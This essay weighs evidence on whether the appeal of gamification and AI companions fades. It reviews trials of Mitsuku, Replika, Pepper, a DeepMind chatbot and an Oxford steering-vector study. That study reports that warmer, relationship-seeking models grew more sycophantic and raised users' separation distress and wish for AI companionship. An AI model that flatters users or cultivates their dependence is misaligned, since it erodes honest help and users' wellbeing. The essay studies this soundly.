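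The researchers report that the video group improved faster for about two weeks, after which the groups improved at a similar pace. If one group gets ahead and both then improve equally fast, the gap between them stays the same, so this isn't a fading effect in the sense used here. A plausible reason is that strength accumulates. Someone who trained harder for two weeks because the video was exciting may still be stronger two weeks later, even if the video no longer affects them.

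The study began with 31 people, and only 15 were still active at the end. Eighteen of the 31 had also taken part in an earlier one-week version, so they were not new to the exercises. Among the controls, those who stayed had been more interested from the start than those who left, which probably made the video's advantage look smaller. The data are too unreliable to estimate the size of the lasting effect, but the study illustrates that enjoyment can start to decline after about a week while the benefit remains.

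### The case against fading

The best-known evidence against premise 1 is Sailer and Homner's meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies and found no significant link between the length of a gamified intervention and its effect on behavior. That finding rests on only ten experiments with 951 participants, so it doesn't clearly outweigh the single courses described above. Sorting ten experiments by length, from a day to more than half a year, leaves very few in each category, so only a large difference would be detectable.

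The meta-analysis also compares different studies, not early and late measurements of the same people. Designers may put more work into a game meant for a whole semester than into one meant for an afternoon. If longer studies tend to have better games, the effects could fade in every one of them and the meta-analysis would still find no link between study length and effect size. So the result counts somewhat against the idea that gamification reliably stops working after a few weeks, but it can't show that effects last.

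Grangeia and colleagues' four-week study gave medical students a game with levels, medals and encouraging messages. This evidence is more direct because the study tracked behavior daily and had a control group. It found a lasting benefit, but that doesn't conflict much with the Brazilian results, in which the effects also lasted four weeks before falling.

### How often, how fast and how far

Gamification helped at first in seven of the controlled studies above: the Brazilian and Czech courses and the studies by Sanchez, Mitchell, Mavletova, Putz and Grangeia and their colleagues. In all but Grangeia's, the benefit later shrank on at least one measure. This count makes fading look somewhat more common than it is. One of the six is about forgetting after a workshop. Selecting studies with a good first result also favours those where that result was partly luck, and their later results would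 tend to be worse even if the true effect were constant. Finally, some studies had several measures and count as fading even though the benefit held up on others.

When effects shrank during use, they usually did so within one to two months. The Brazilian researchers suggest that teachers have a "safe period" of about four weeks before a game's effect starts to decline. That figure is too precise given that it comes from one university, and Mitchell's app was already losing some of its effect within four weeks. In the quiz study, the benefit was gone by the second test.

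The size of the decline varies widely, even within a single study. The Codebench game's effect on attempts fell to about 7% of its initial size at its lowest, while its effect on logins never fell below 70%. The lead on practice tests in the Czech business courses disappeared, but the earlier start on course materials in the technology course did not shrink noticeably. Any claim about how quickly the effect of gamification fades therefore needs to specify which outcome it refers to.

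*Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* recommends that gamification studies last at least 12 weeks, because the final rise in the effect may not begin until after 10 or 12 weeks. The Codebench study would have shown a moderate to large effect on attempts if it had covered only the first four weeks, no effect if it had covered only weeks 5 and 6, and a moderate effect if it had covered only the last two weeks.

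Twelve weeks is a reasonable minimum for a course like this one, but there is no particular reason to expect it to suit a different product. The effect on attempts was still rising when the term ended, so even 14 weeks was too short to show where it would settle. Measuring several times matters at least as much as running a long trial, because researchers who test only once, at the end of 12 weeks, can't distinguish an effect that fell and recovered from one that never changed. Nearly all of these studies ended with the course, so they provide almost no evidence about how badges affect people who use them for a year.

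Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Gamification's effects often shrink within a month or two, but some last at least until the end of term, and a few may partly recover.

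## Why badges lose their pull, and whether conversation should

According to premise 3, AI companions lose their effect for the same reasons that gamification does. Most gamification trials can't show what those reasons are, because they measure only whether an effect shrank. Psychologists have at least four explanations for why a reward stops working. These lead to different predictions about companions, and several can apply to the same badge.

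### Four explanations for fading rewards

Habituation is the simplest explanation. A badge on a homework site looks much the same each time, so students respond to it less and less. The response usually returns after a break or when the stimulus changes. A companion's replies change constantly, which should slow habituation, but people may still get used to whatever the replies have in common. In the University of Amsterdam's *Your best friend ChatGPT* (2025), the communication scientist Margot van der Goot attributes people's bond with such chatbots partly to their always being friendly, available and affirming. Someone who reports a small success every evening may get an enthusiastic reply each time, even though the wording varies. If people habituate to that sameness, praise and sympathy will lose their force, while advice about a particular quarrel may stay just as useful.

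Rewards can also fade because the content runs out. A game has a limited number of levels, and a player who has finished them has little reason to return. A break doesn't help, but new levels do. A language model can keep producing new sentences, but its users may still run out of things to discover. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes self-expansion theory, which holds that people form close relationships partly to grow. Some of the early excitement comes from learning about a new friend or partner. There isn't much to learn about a chatbot, so this excitement should end early. But an accepting partner also helps people explore new sides of themselves, and a chatbot can do that for as long as they have something to explore.

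The third explanation is that rewards feel controlling. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people stay motivated when they feel that they are acting by choice, are good at what they do and are connected to others. A reward that feels like an attempt to steer them undermines their sense of choice. A closely related finding, the overjustification effect, is that rewarding people for something they already enjoy can make them less interested in it. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who already liked to draw. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, those children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had received no certificate or had received one unexpectedly.

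Habituation and a lack of new content can reduce a badge's effect to zero. Control can make the effect negative, leaving people less motivated than if they had never received badges. This would fit Hanus and Fox's course, where the gamified students became less motivated than the others. For companions, this explanation predicts no fading as long as people talk to them simply because they want to, but it becomes relevant when a company starts to reward people for talking.

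Finally, a badge may stand for nothing that the person values. A black belt in judo represents years of practice, and other judo players respect it. A badge for logging in ten days in a row shows only that the person logged in. It may please people until they think about what it is worth, and a chatbot's warmth could lose its appeal in the same way.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 492 people spent 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner online. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only if they thought the AI was human. So how close a warm message makes people feel depends partly on who they think sent it. A single session can't show whether that belief matters more over time,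 as users reflect on it, or less, as they get used to talking to a machine.

### Why a bond might grow instead

Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, gives the main reason to expect conversation to behave differently from badges. It holds that people become close by disclosing more about themselves, both in breadth (the range of things they talk about) and in depth (how personal those things are). *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), a study of conversations with a chatbot, uses the theory's three layers of depth: an outer layer of basic facts such as age, a middle layer of attitudes and opinions, and a core of fears, needs and things people are ashamed of.

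Someone might tell a companion about their job in the first week, about their dislike of their boss in the third, and in the tenth that they are terrified of being fired, as their father was. By then the companion is no longer new, but that conversation may matter more to them than any earlier one. If so, S would be lower than L in the formula used earlier. Badges don't become more personal in this way as a user earns more of them.

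According to the theory, people keep disclosing while the rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks, and they can also pull back, so not every relationship will deepen. If a companion responds to a confession with something cheerful but irrelevant, the user may not confide in it again.

A second reason for growth is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after repeated encounters. Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) discuss it in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* as one influence on how people come to see robots. But people encounter badges repeatedly too, so mere exposure alone gives no reason to expect companions to do better.

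### A chatbot that people tired of

Some of the clearest evidence that conversation can lose its appeal comes from a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University. In the study, 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times in three weeks, for at least five minutes each time. Mitsuku, now called Kuki, relies on scripts, unlike current companions, but it was among the best chatbots of its time and won five Loebner Prizes for the most human-like computer program.

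Over the sessions, participants gave lower ratings for measures such as intimacy, empathy and interaction quality, and they never felt much friendship. According to Laban and colleagues' summary, participants said that Mitsuku became predictable after the first session. The Tilburg researchers explain in *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019) that people at first found Mitsuku funny and admired how much it knew, but were soon disappointed. Mitsuku repeated itself, remembered little of earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible replies, and people felt that it lacked humour and empathy.

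*I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* makes it possible to compare these impressions with what Mitsuku wrote. Its researchers classified the statements in all 420 conversations of 60 randomly chosen participants. Jokes made up about 3% of Mitsuku's statements, and neither this share nor the share of empathic statements changed significantly over the seven sessions. So people seem to have become harder to amuse while Mitsuku joked about as often as before, which is consistent with habituation. But if Mitsuku was repeating its jokes, a lack of new content would explain the change equally well.

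Mitsuku's statements about itself fell from 28% of what it wrote in the first session to 20% in the last, perhaps because a scripted character has limited material about itself. The participants disclosed things about themselves roughly as often at the end as at the start. Their liking for Mitsuku seems to have declined more than their willingness to talk about themselves, though they had agreed to seven conversations and might not have come back otherwise.

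Everyone in the study talked to Mitsuku, so there was no control group. The ratings may have fallen partly because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer. Disappointment may also have lowered them. Laban and colleagues note that people often expect a lot of social robots and rate them as less social when they fall short, and the same could be true of an award-winning chatbot. Still, the complaints about repetition and bad memory are so specific that Mitsuku's own faults probably caused much of the decline. Current companions have these faults much less.

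### Bonds that grew over time

Research on the companion app Replika points in the other direction. For *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 users over 12 weeks. Bonds formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but the process varied a lot between people. Users became more attached when Replika could do a variety of things with them and met deeper needs, such as social contact and self-reflection. Technical problems and unpredictable events could hold a relationship back or end it.

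These 25 users weren't already attached when the study began, because they had recently started using Replika, as Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development*, explains. In an earlier study, the researchers had interviewed 18 people in established relationships with it. Such people can describe how their own bond developed, but a sample made up only of them leaves out anyone who lost interest after two weeks.

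The 12-week study avoids the worst of this problem, but its participants had chosen to use a companion app, so they probably liked the idea more than most people do. It also had no comparison group, and interviews can't measure how much stronger a bond has become.

*A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks, with a questionnaire every two weeks. They talked about everything from emotional problems to daily routines, but the range of topics could narrow as the relationship matured. They may have been running out of things to say, or they may have learned what they liked using Replika for. The depth of their conversations developed in at least four different ways, so no single curve describes all users. Some found even talk about everyday activities intimate, so a transcript full of small talk doesn't prove that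 a relationship is shallow.

Laban and colleagues measured disclosure more directly. They had 39 adults in Britain talk to Pepper, a humanoid robot, over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. In each session, Pepper asked how the person's day or week had been, then asked two questions about a new topic, such as work, friendships or money. A hidden researcher controlled Pepper and picked its responses from a short list of phrases like "I understand" and "I am sorry to hear that".

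People's answers became about five words longer with each session. For those whose questions didn't mention the Covid-19 pandemic, the fitted line rises from about 46 words per answer in the first session to about 90 in the tenth. The topics came in random order, so the increase wasn't due to more personal questions being saved for later sessions. Over time, participants also rated Pepper as warmer and more competent, and the conversations as better. They were in a better mood after a session than before it, and the size of this improvement didn't change significantly over the five weeks.

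Reported loneliness also fell, by about 0.05 points per session on a seven-point scale. But everyone in the study talked to Pepper, and the two groups differed only in whether the robot's questions mentioned the pandemic, so it's impossible to know whether people would have felt less lonely anyway. They may also have said more because they grew comfortable talking to a webcam.

The same team found the same increases when they repeated the experiment with unpaid carers of sick or elderly friends or relatives (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*). Five weeks may be too short to support the team's claim, made after the first experiment, that prolonged interaction with a robot can overcome novelty effects, since most of the Codebench game's effects also lasted four weeks before they fell.

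*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is both the largest and the shortest of these studies. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that kept no information between sessions, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

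Closeness to the chatbot rose in all three groups by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The average across the sessions was about 4.2. Participants also described their conversations as more intimate, disclosed more, became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, and rated it as more competent and more useful. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change, which suggests that they weren't simply rating everything higher.

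Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the random assignment tests only the effect of personalisation. The topics may explain some of the increase. One of the first was healthy relationships in general, while another was boundaries with a particular person in the participant's life, which invites more personal answers. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of participants who didn't finish the study, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less each day.

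| Study | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku, three weeks | | Participants' disclosure; Mitsuku's jokes and empathy | Quality of interaction, intimacy, friendship; Mitsuku's disclosure |
| Replika interviews and questionnaires, 12 weeks | Attachment, with much variation | | Range of topics, for some users |
| Pepper, five weeks | Length of answers, warmth, competence, quality of interaction | Improvement in mood per session | Loneliness |
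| DeepMind chatbot, five days | Closeness, disclosure, competence, usefulness, willingness to take advice | Appropriateness | |

None of these studies had a group that went without the chatbot or robot, so they show how T(t) changed over time but not the treatment effect.

### Variety is probably not the main reason

Pepper is a counterexample to an obvious explanation for the contrast with Mitsuku, that a modern chatbot writes something new every time. Pepper's stock phrases were surely no more varied than Mitsuku's replies, yet people opened up to it more and more. They also found its responses more comforting as the weeks went by, though they kept hearing the same phrases, which is direct evidence against rapid habituation to sympathy.

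Laban and colleagues suggest that having a body may help a robot avoid the decline seen with Mitsuku. But their participants saw Pepper only on a screen, and people also grew closer to DeepMind's chatbot, which has no body.

If I had to choose an explanation from so few studies, I might choose a different one, which is that Pepper's replies made sense and its questions were about the participants.

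A researcher picked each of Pepper's responses to fit what the person had just said, whereas the chatbot Mitsuku often replied inappropriately. Pepper also asked about a new part of each person's life in every session, so the participants supplied the new material. People likewise disclosed more to Mitsuku when it asked more questions.

The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they weaken the argument that companions avoid the novelty effect because they never repeat themselves. A better argument is that new things keep happening in people's lives for them to talk about, and that personal subjects become easier to raise with practice.

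Reciprocity also seems to matter less than social penetration theory suggests. Mitsuku's disclosures were less intimate than the participants', and *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* suggests that this imbalance may prevent a relationship from forming. But people told Pepper more each week even though it revealed almost nothing about itself. Skjuve's thesis concludes that the theory may have to allow for one-sided disclosure when one partner is a chatbot.

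The evidence against fading is limited by how little people talked. Ten sessions with Pepper, at five to ten minutes each, come to less than two hours, and so do five sessions with DeepMind's chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night passes that total within four days. Habituation to a chatbot's style or its constant praise could easily take longer to appear.

### Does memory help?

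Memory should matter if relationships deepen by building on earlier disclosures. The Tilburg researchers told van Zundert that people liked it when Mitsuku occasionally referred to a previous chat. But in DeepMind's trial, closeness grew no faster with a chatbot that had summaries of earlier conversations than with one that started afresh each day. In the UK trial described in the next section, memory made no difference to enjoyment.

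But memory may have affected what people did. Akbulut and colleagues counted the disclosures in each conversation and found that the number rose by about 0.25 per session with the chatbot that had memory and by about 0.16 with the one that didn't. This result was exploratory, and participants in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate.

A five-day trial is a poor test of a companion's memory because there is little to remember. After six months, a user may have mentioned a divorce, a sister's illness and dozens of colleagues. A companion that forgets the divorce and asks how the husband is doing could do more damage than one that never claimed to remember anything. If shallow memory makes companions lose their appeal, the decline should come late, after most trials have ended.

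### New models

Companies regularly replace the language models behind their chatbots, which could make an old companion interesting again. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of isolated college students living with robot pets, treats novelty as something that changes over time, not only a brief phase at the start. It cites earlier research in which older adults came to appreciate a social robot more as they learned what it could do. A better model gives people more to discover, while badges stay the same unless someone redesigns the game.

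But a new model can also disrupt a relationship. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers. Updates probably help most with people who use a companion for entertainment and have grown bored. To people who are attached to it, a sudden change of personality may feel like a friend behaving strangely.

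None of the studies above tested an update, so how long any renewed interest lasts is unknown. Updates also make trials harder to interpret. If a better model arrives in week 6, it may increase the companion's effect, and researchers could mistake the increase for a familiarisation effect. If they keep the same model for a year to avoid this, they may find a decline that ordinary users, who get updates, would not experience. A companion that keeps its appeal only because of updates still has a novelty effect, which the company keeps renewing.

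### Two mixed cases

Why a product's appeal fades depends on its features, and some products combine features of games and companions. Replika, for example, has long given users experience points for chatting, so the interviews with its users were partly about a gamified product.

Suppose a woman talks to a companion most evenings because it helps her unwind. The app then starts awarding points and counting how many days in a row she has used it. At first she enjoys both. By day 60 she sometimes opens the app only to protect her streak, and when she misses a day and the count returns to zero, she stops using it. Overjustification would explain this well, and she might have kept talking happily without the points and the streak.

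The company's figures would show steady use and then a sudden collapse, but the company could not tell from either how much she liked the conversations. To find out, it could switch off the streaks for a random half of its users and compare the groups over several months. The evidence from gamification applies directly to this app's streaks, but not to its conversations.

In a hypothetical statistics course with no points or badges, students play doctors tracing an epidemic. Each week's analysis determines what happens next, and the characters refer back to the students' earlier decisions. The story is new every week, the students make real choices, and a correct answer matters because it saves a patient they have come to know. This course avoids most of the reasons badges fade, at least until the plot ends, and students may care more about the characters in week 10 than they did in week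 1.

A story alone isn't enough. Codebench had a medieval fantasy world, but most of the game's effect on the time students spent writing code had disappeared by the middle of the term. Its students fought monsters by solving programming problems that had nothing to do with monsters, while in the epidemic course the statistics are part of the story. A long study of such a course would probably be a better guide to AI companions than another study of points and leaderboards.

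## A four-week trial that separated enjoying an AI from wanting it

The studies of Mitsuku, Replika, Pepper and DeepMind's chatbot followed people's feelings over time, but did not make clear which changes the companion caused. A larger trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, makes this easier to judge because it randomly varied how much an AI behaved as if it wanted a bond with people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to the AI every weekday for four weeks and rate how engaging, likeable and helpful it was after each of the 20 conversations. These repeated ratings make the trial the most direct test so far of whether a companion's appeal fades.

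### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People mostly seek out what they enjoy, but liking and wanting can separate. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in key parts of the brain. These rats never sought food or any other reward, yet when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, their faces showed the usual signs of pleasure. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats pursued food more but did not seem to like it any better.

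The theory uses this to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system overreact to reminders of it, so they want the drug more and more even if it gives them only as much pleasure as before, or less. They may not be aware of wanting it. In one experiment, cocaine users given two buttons kept pressing the one that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that they were pressing both equally and that neither delivered any drug.

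Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether something milder could happen with AI. For example, a man might enjoy his evening chats with a companion less each week but find them increasingly hard to give up.

### How the trial worked

A relationship-seeking AI is a model that behaves as if it wants a bond with the user. In this trial, it showed humour and personality, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences, gradually disclosed things about itself and seemed invested in the user.

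The researchers controlled this behavior from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. During the trial, they changed the activations h at one layer of the model to

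h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. A positive λ makes the model warmer and more personal, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Each participant had one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. Having five settings let the researchers draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases.

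Instructing a model to be warm would have been easier, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a less friendly style, models with written instructions became about 4 points less relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, while models with a strong steering vector hardly changed.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. People who used the warmer models may therefore have been reacting partly to flattery.

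The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, and gave the AI access to earlier conversations for only some of them. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes, for a total of about 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes over the month. The researchers paid participants, and 89% completed the study. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

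The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking settings (the warm models) and the two relationship-avoiding ones (the cold models), so the trial mainly tests whether the appeal of warmth lasts. Few people would choose a cold model as a companion. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. The trial has no group without AI, though for some outcomes it couldn't have one, because people can't rate how engaging a chatbot is if they don't have one.

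### The warm models lost most of their lead

The table shows the warm models' average lead over the cold ones across the month, in points on scales from 0 to 100, and how that lead changed.

| Outcome | Average lead of the warm models | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 | Shrank |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 | No clear change |
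| Mood after a conversation, allowing for mood before it | 2.9 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Shrank |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Not tracked during the month |

The warm models' lead over the cold models in engagingness fell by 62% between the first conversation and the twentieth. Slightly more than half of that drop came from people finding the cold models more engaging, and the rest came from people finding the warm models less so. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, that is a fall of about 3.2 points and a rise of about 3.6, which together make up the whole change of about 7 points.

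If only the warm models' ratings had changed, their lead would have fallen from 11 points to about 8. Part of that 3.2-point drop may come from the tendency, discussed earlier, to give higher ratings the first time one answers a question. That bias would affect warm and cold models alike, so it can't explain why the gap narrowed. But it would mean that people's liking for the warm models fell less than the ratings did, and that their liking for the cold ones rose more.

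The treatment effect faded, but quite differently from the way a game's effect fades when students tire of it. After 20 conversations, people found a warm AI almost as engaging as on the first day. They had also got used to a cold one, or had learned what it was good for, which is more like a familiarisation effect in the comparison condition.

The trial also doesn't show where the lead would have settled. The researchers modelled the change as a straight line. If that line continued, the remaining 4 points would disappear after about 11 more conversations, and people would then start to find the cold models more engaging. If the lead was levelling off, it could have stayed at 3 or 4 points for years.

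People felt better after talking to a warm model than a cold one, but this advantage also shrank by about 0.08 points per session, from roughly 3.7 points at the start to 2.1 at the end. People who talked to Pepper showed no such decline, but they had only ten sessions.

### More warmth was not always better

People found the AI most engaging at about λ = 0.5 and liked it less at λ = 1, where its displays of emotion and claims of lived experience were strongest. Attachment also peaked at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Their earlier test with 297 people suggests that the strongest setting hardly made the replies less coherent, so bad writing probably doesn't explain why people liked it less.

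This affects how to interpret the other results, because the average for the warm models combines a setting people liked a lot with one that put some of them off. It also means commercial models, at around 0.3, were already fairly close to the most appealing dose.

### Emotional conversations faded faster

Emotional topics made the AI 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session. This lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so by the twentieth session, emotional conversations were about 1.6 points less engaging than political ones. In relative terms, this reversal was larger than anything warmth produced.

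Conversations became less engaging even though participants became more open and the relationship deepened in the way that social penetration theory describes. Participants who discussed emotional topics were 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal information than the others after a week, and 9.3 points more comfortable after four weeks. The drop in engagement is a problem for the argument that companions keep their appeal because people's lives supply new material and personal subjects get easier to raise.

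The emotional conversations also complicate Kirk and colleagues' inference that people got used to the AI's pleasant qualities but not to its usefulness. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the AI, at the start or later, but they rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones on average, and this gap widened over the weeks. If someone describes the same difficult boss for the tenth time, the AI's advice may well seem less useful than it did at first.

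Memory made no difference to any of these ratings, although 84% of the people whose AI had access to earlier conversations thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others.

### Signs of growing attachment

Enjoyment of the warm models declined slightly, but several signs of attachment increased. The researchers' main measure was separation distress, which they assessed each week by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It also rose by 1.9 points per week across all models, and somewhat faster at the warmer settings.

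Attachment also grows in human relationships as the early excitement wears off, and people don't usually consider that unhealthy. Kirk and colleagues argue that the AI relationships were different because people felt less and less understood. Their sense of being understood and connected fell by an average of 1.7 points per week, and faster with warm models. People still felt much more understood by a warm model than by a cold one, but the difference was narrowing.

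In DeepMind's five-day trial, by contrast, people felt closer to the chatbot each day. People in the British trial first answered the question about feeling understood after about a week, when DeepMind's trial would already have ended. Both results could be right if closeness rises for some days and then declines, since a five-day study would measure only the rise.

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the AI's servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and finishing immediately. The payment was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the group that had only one conversation. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more separation distress, so the choice probably reflects some real attachment.

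But on average, the warm and cold models did not differ significantly on this measure. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

The best evidence that wanting increased is how people rated, before and after the month, their likelihood of seeking companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the future. After adjusting for their first answers, people who had used warm models scored 5.8 points higher at the end than people who had used cold ones, with a plausible range of 3.2 to 8.5. Discussing emotional topics raised the score by 7.4 points. Both comparisons are between randomly assigned groups, and neither depends on how people felt about losing this particular AI.

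In the single-conversation study, warmth had no clear effect on this intention a month later. That suggests the effect requires repeated contact. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so the two groups could have differed in ways that affected their answers, even though they came from the same pool.

Warm models also led people to place the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and made them more inclined to think that AI in general seems conscious.

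### Did liking and wanting come apart?

Gausen states the finding most strongly in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, saying that "liking decreases while wanting increases". Gausen adds that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. But the trial couldn't measure that, because the conversations were scheduled and paid for, so people had little opportunity to talk more if they wanted to or less if they were bored. They reported an *intention* to seek more companionship, and nobody checked whether they later did.

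The rise in separation distress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. If repeated conversations gradually made people want the AI more, distress should have risen noticeably in the second and third weeks. People often don't notice they are attached to something until they are about to lose it, which could explain the timing. But distress also rose among people with cold models. Some may have been sad to lose a pleasant daily routine or the money. If the researchers had extended access for a random half of the participants, they could have seen how much of the rise came from the approaching loss of access.

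Sadness at parting may not be a good measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory partly in opposition to the view that addicts take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. They point out that people relapse months after withdrawal ends, and that some addictive drugs cause only weak withdrawal. They describe wanting as an urge towards something, often set off by a reminder, and distinguish it from distress at losing that thing, though withdrawal can strengthen the urge. For an AI companion, a better measure of wanting might be how often someone feels an urge to open the app on seeing its icon.

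Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals by estimating whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose in about 45% of people, both fell in 19%, and liking rose while distress fell in 13%. The remaining 23% or so wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency formation.

The 23% of participants whose distress rose while their liking fell are a smaller group than coincidence alone would produce. Overall, about 68% of participants had rising distress and about 42% had falling liking. If the two trends were unrelated, 0.68 × 0.42, or between 28% and 29%, would show both. People who came to like the AI less therefore also tended to want it less, and liking and wanting mostly moved together across individuals.

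Warm models made the worrying combination more common. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 20 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 12 who had emotional conversations with a warm model instead of political conversations with a cold one. Because participants were randomly assigned, the models probably caused this increase. But some increase would be expected even if liking and wanting were unrelated. Distress was rising for most people anyway, and warm models lost appeal while cold ones gained it, so more users of warm models would show both falling appeal and rising distress.

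The classification also depends only on the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose enjoyment fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by one point is classified the same way as someone who stopped enjoying the AI and came to dread the end of every chat.

Lonelier people are a possible exception. Participants with worse social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. They could have wanted company because they had little of it, which is an ordinary reason to want it. Heavy AI users also reported more distress and more interest in future companionship. The researchers tested whether warm emotional conversations affected some kinds of people more than others, but none of the 104 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing.

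The trial provides good evidence that warm AI can increase people's interest in AI companionship even as the AI itself becomes slightly less appealing, but much weaker evidence that people increasingly wanted the AI as they talked to it.

### No lasting improvement in wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

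Warm models did not improve users' emotional or social health more than cold ones did. The estimated effect was −0.02 SD for emotional health (plausible range −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 SD for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). Both ranges exclude even a small effect of 0.2 SD. So the better mood after a warm conversation apparently did not build into a benefit that the questionnaires could detect.

This result concerns warmth, not AI companionship as a whole. If both kinds of model had made people equally less lonely, the difference between them would still be zero. Participants represented the general population, so many probably weren't lonely to begin with, and they talked to the models for at most ten minutes a day. The researchers also didn't measure wellbeing during the month, so a benefit could have appeared in the first week and vanished by the fourth.

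Topic did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse (range 0.02 to 0.17) than people who discussed politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations had been harmful or the political ones helpful, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. People who discussed emotions ended up about as well as that group, and those who discussed politics did somewhat better.

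Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as an opportunity cost, because the conversations seem to have done no harm but took time people could have spent on something better. Topics were assigned at random, which supports the finding of a gap between emotional and political conversations. But the claim that emotional conversations were a missed benefit rather than a harm rests on a non-random comparison with the single-conversation group. It is also not obvious why debating policy with a chatbot should make people feel better.

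All these results come from Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which was already much smaller than the best models when the trial took place. The researchers needed a model whose internal activations they could change, which the leading companies don't allow with theirs. A current companion might keep people interested for longer or give better emotional advice, but it might also make users more attached, so the model's age doesn't clearly make the findings too optimistic or too pessimistic.

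### What training on first impressions gets wrong

Developers commonly train chatbots by showing people two replies to a message, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Kirk and colleagues argue that this method overestimates how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run, because people judge the replies when warmth is most appealing. In their data, the relationship-seeking model's lead in engagingness was nearly three times as large after one conversation as after twenty.

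The warm models were still ahead after four weeks, so a developer who only wanted the more engaging kind would choose warmth based on either the first-day or the final ratings. First-day ratings could mislead the developer if warmth had a drawback. Suppose a warmer model is less accurate, and this lowers its ratings by a constant 6 points. It would still be ahead by 5 points on the first day (11 − 6), but behind by 2 after four weeks (4 − 6). A developer who relied on first-day ratings would choose the warm model, even though users would rate the accurate one higher by the end of the trial.

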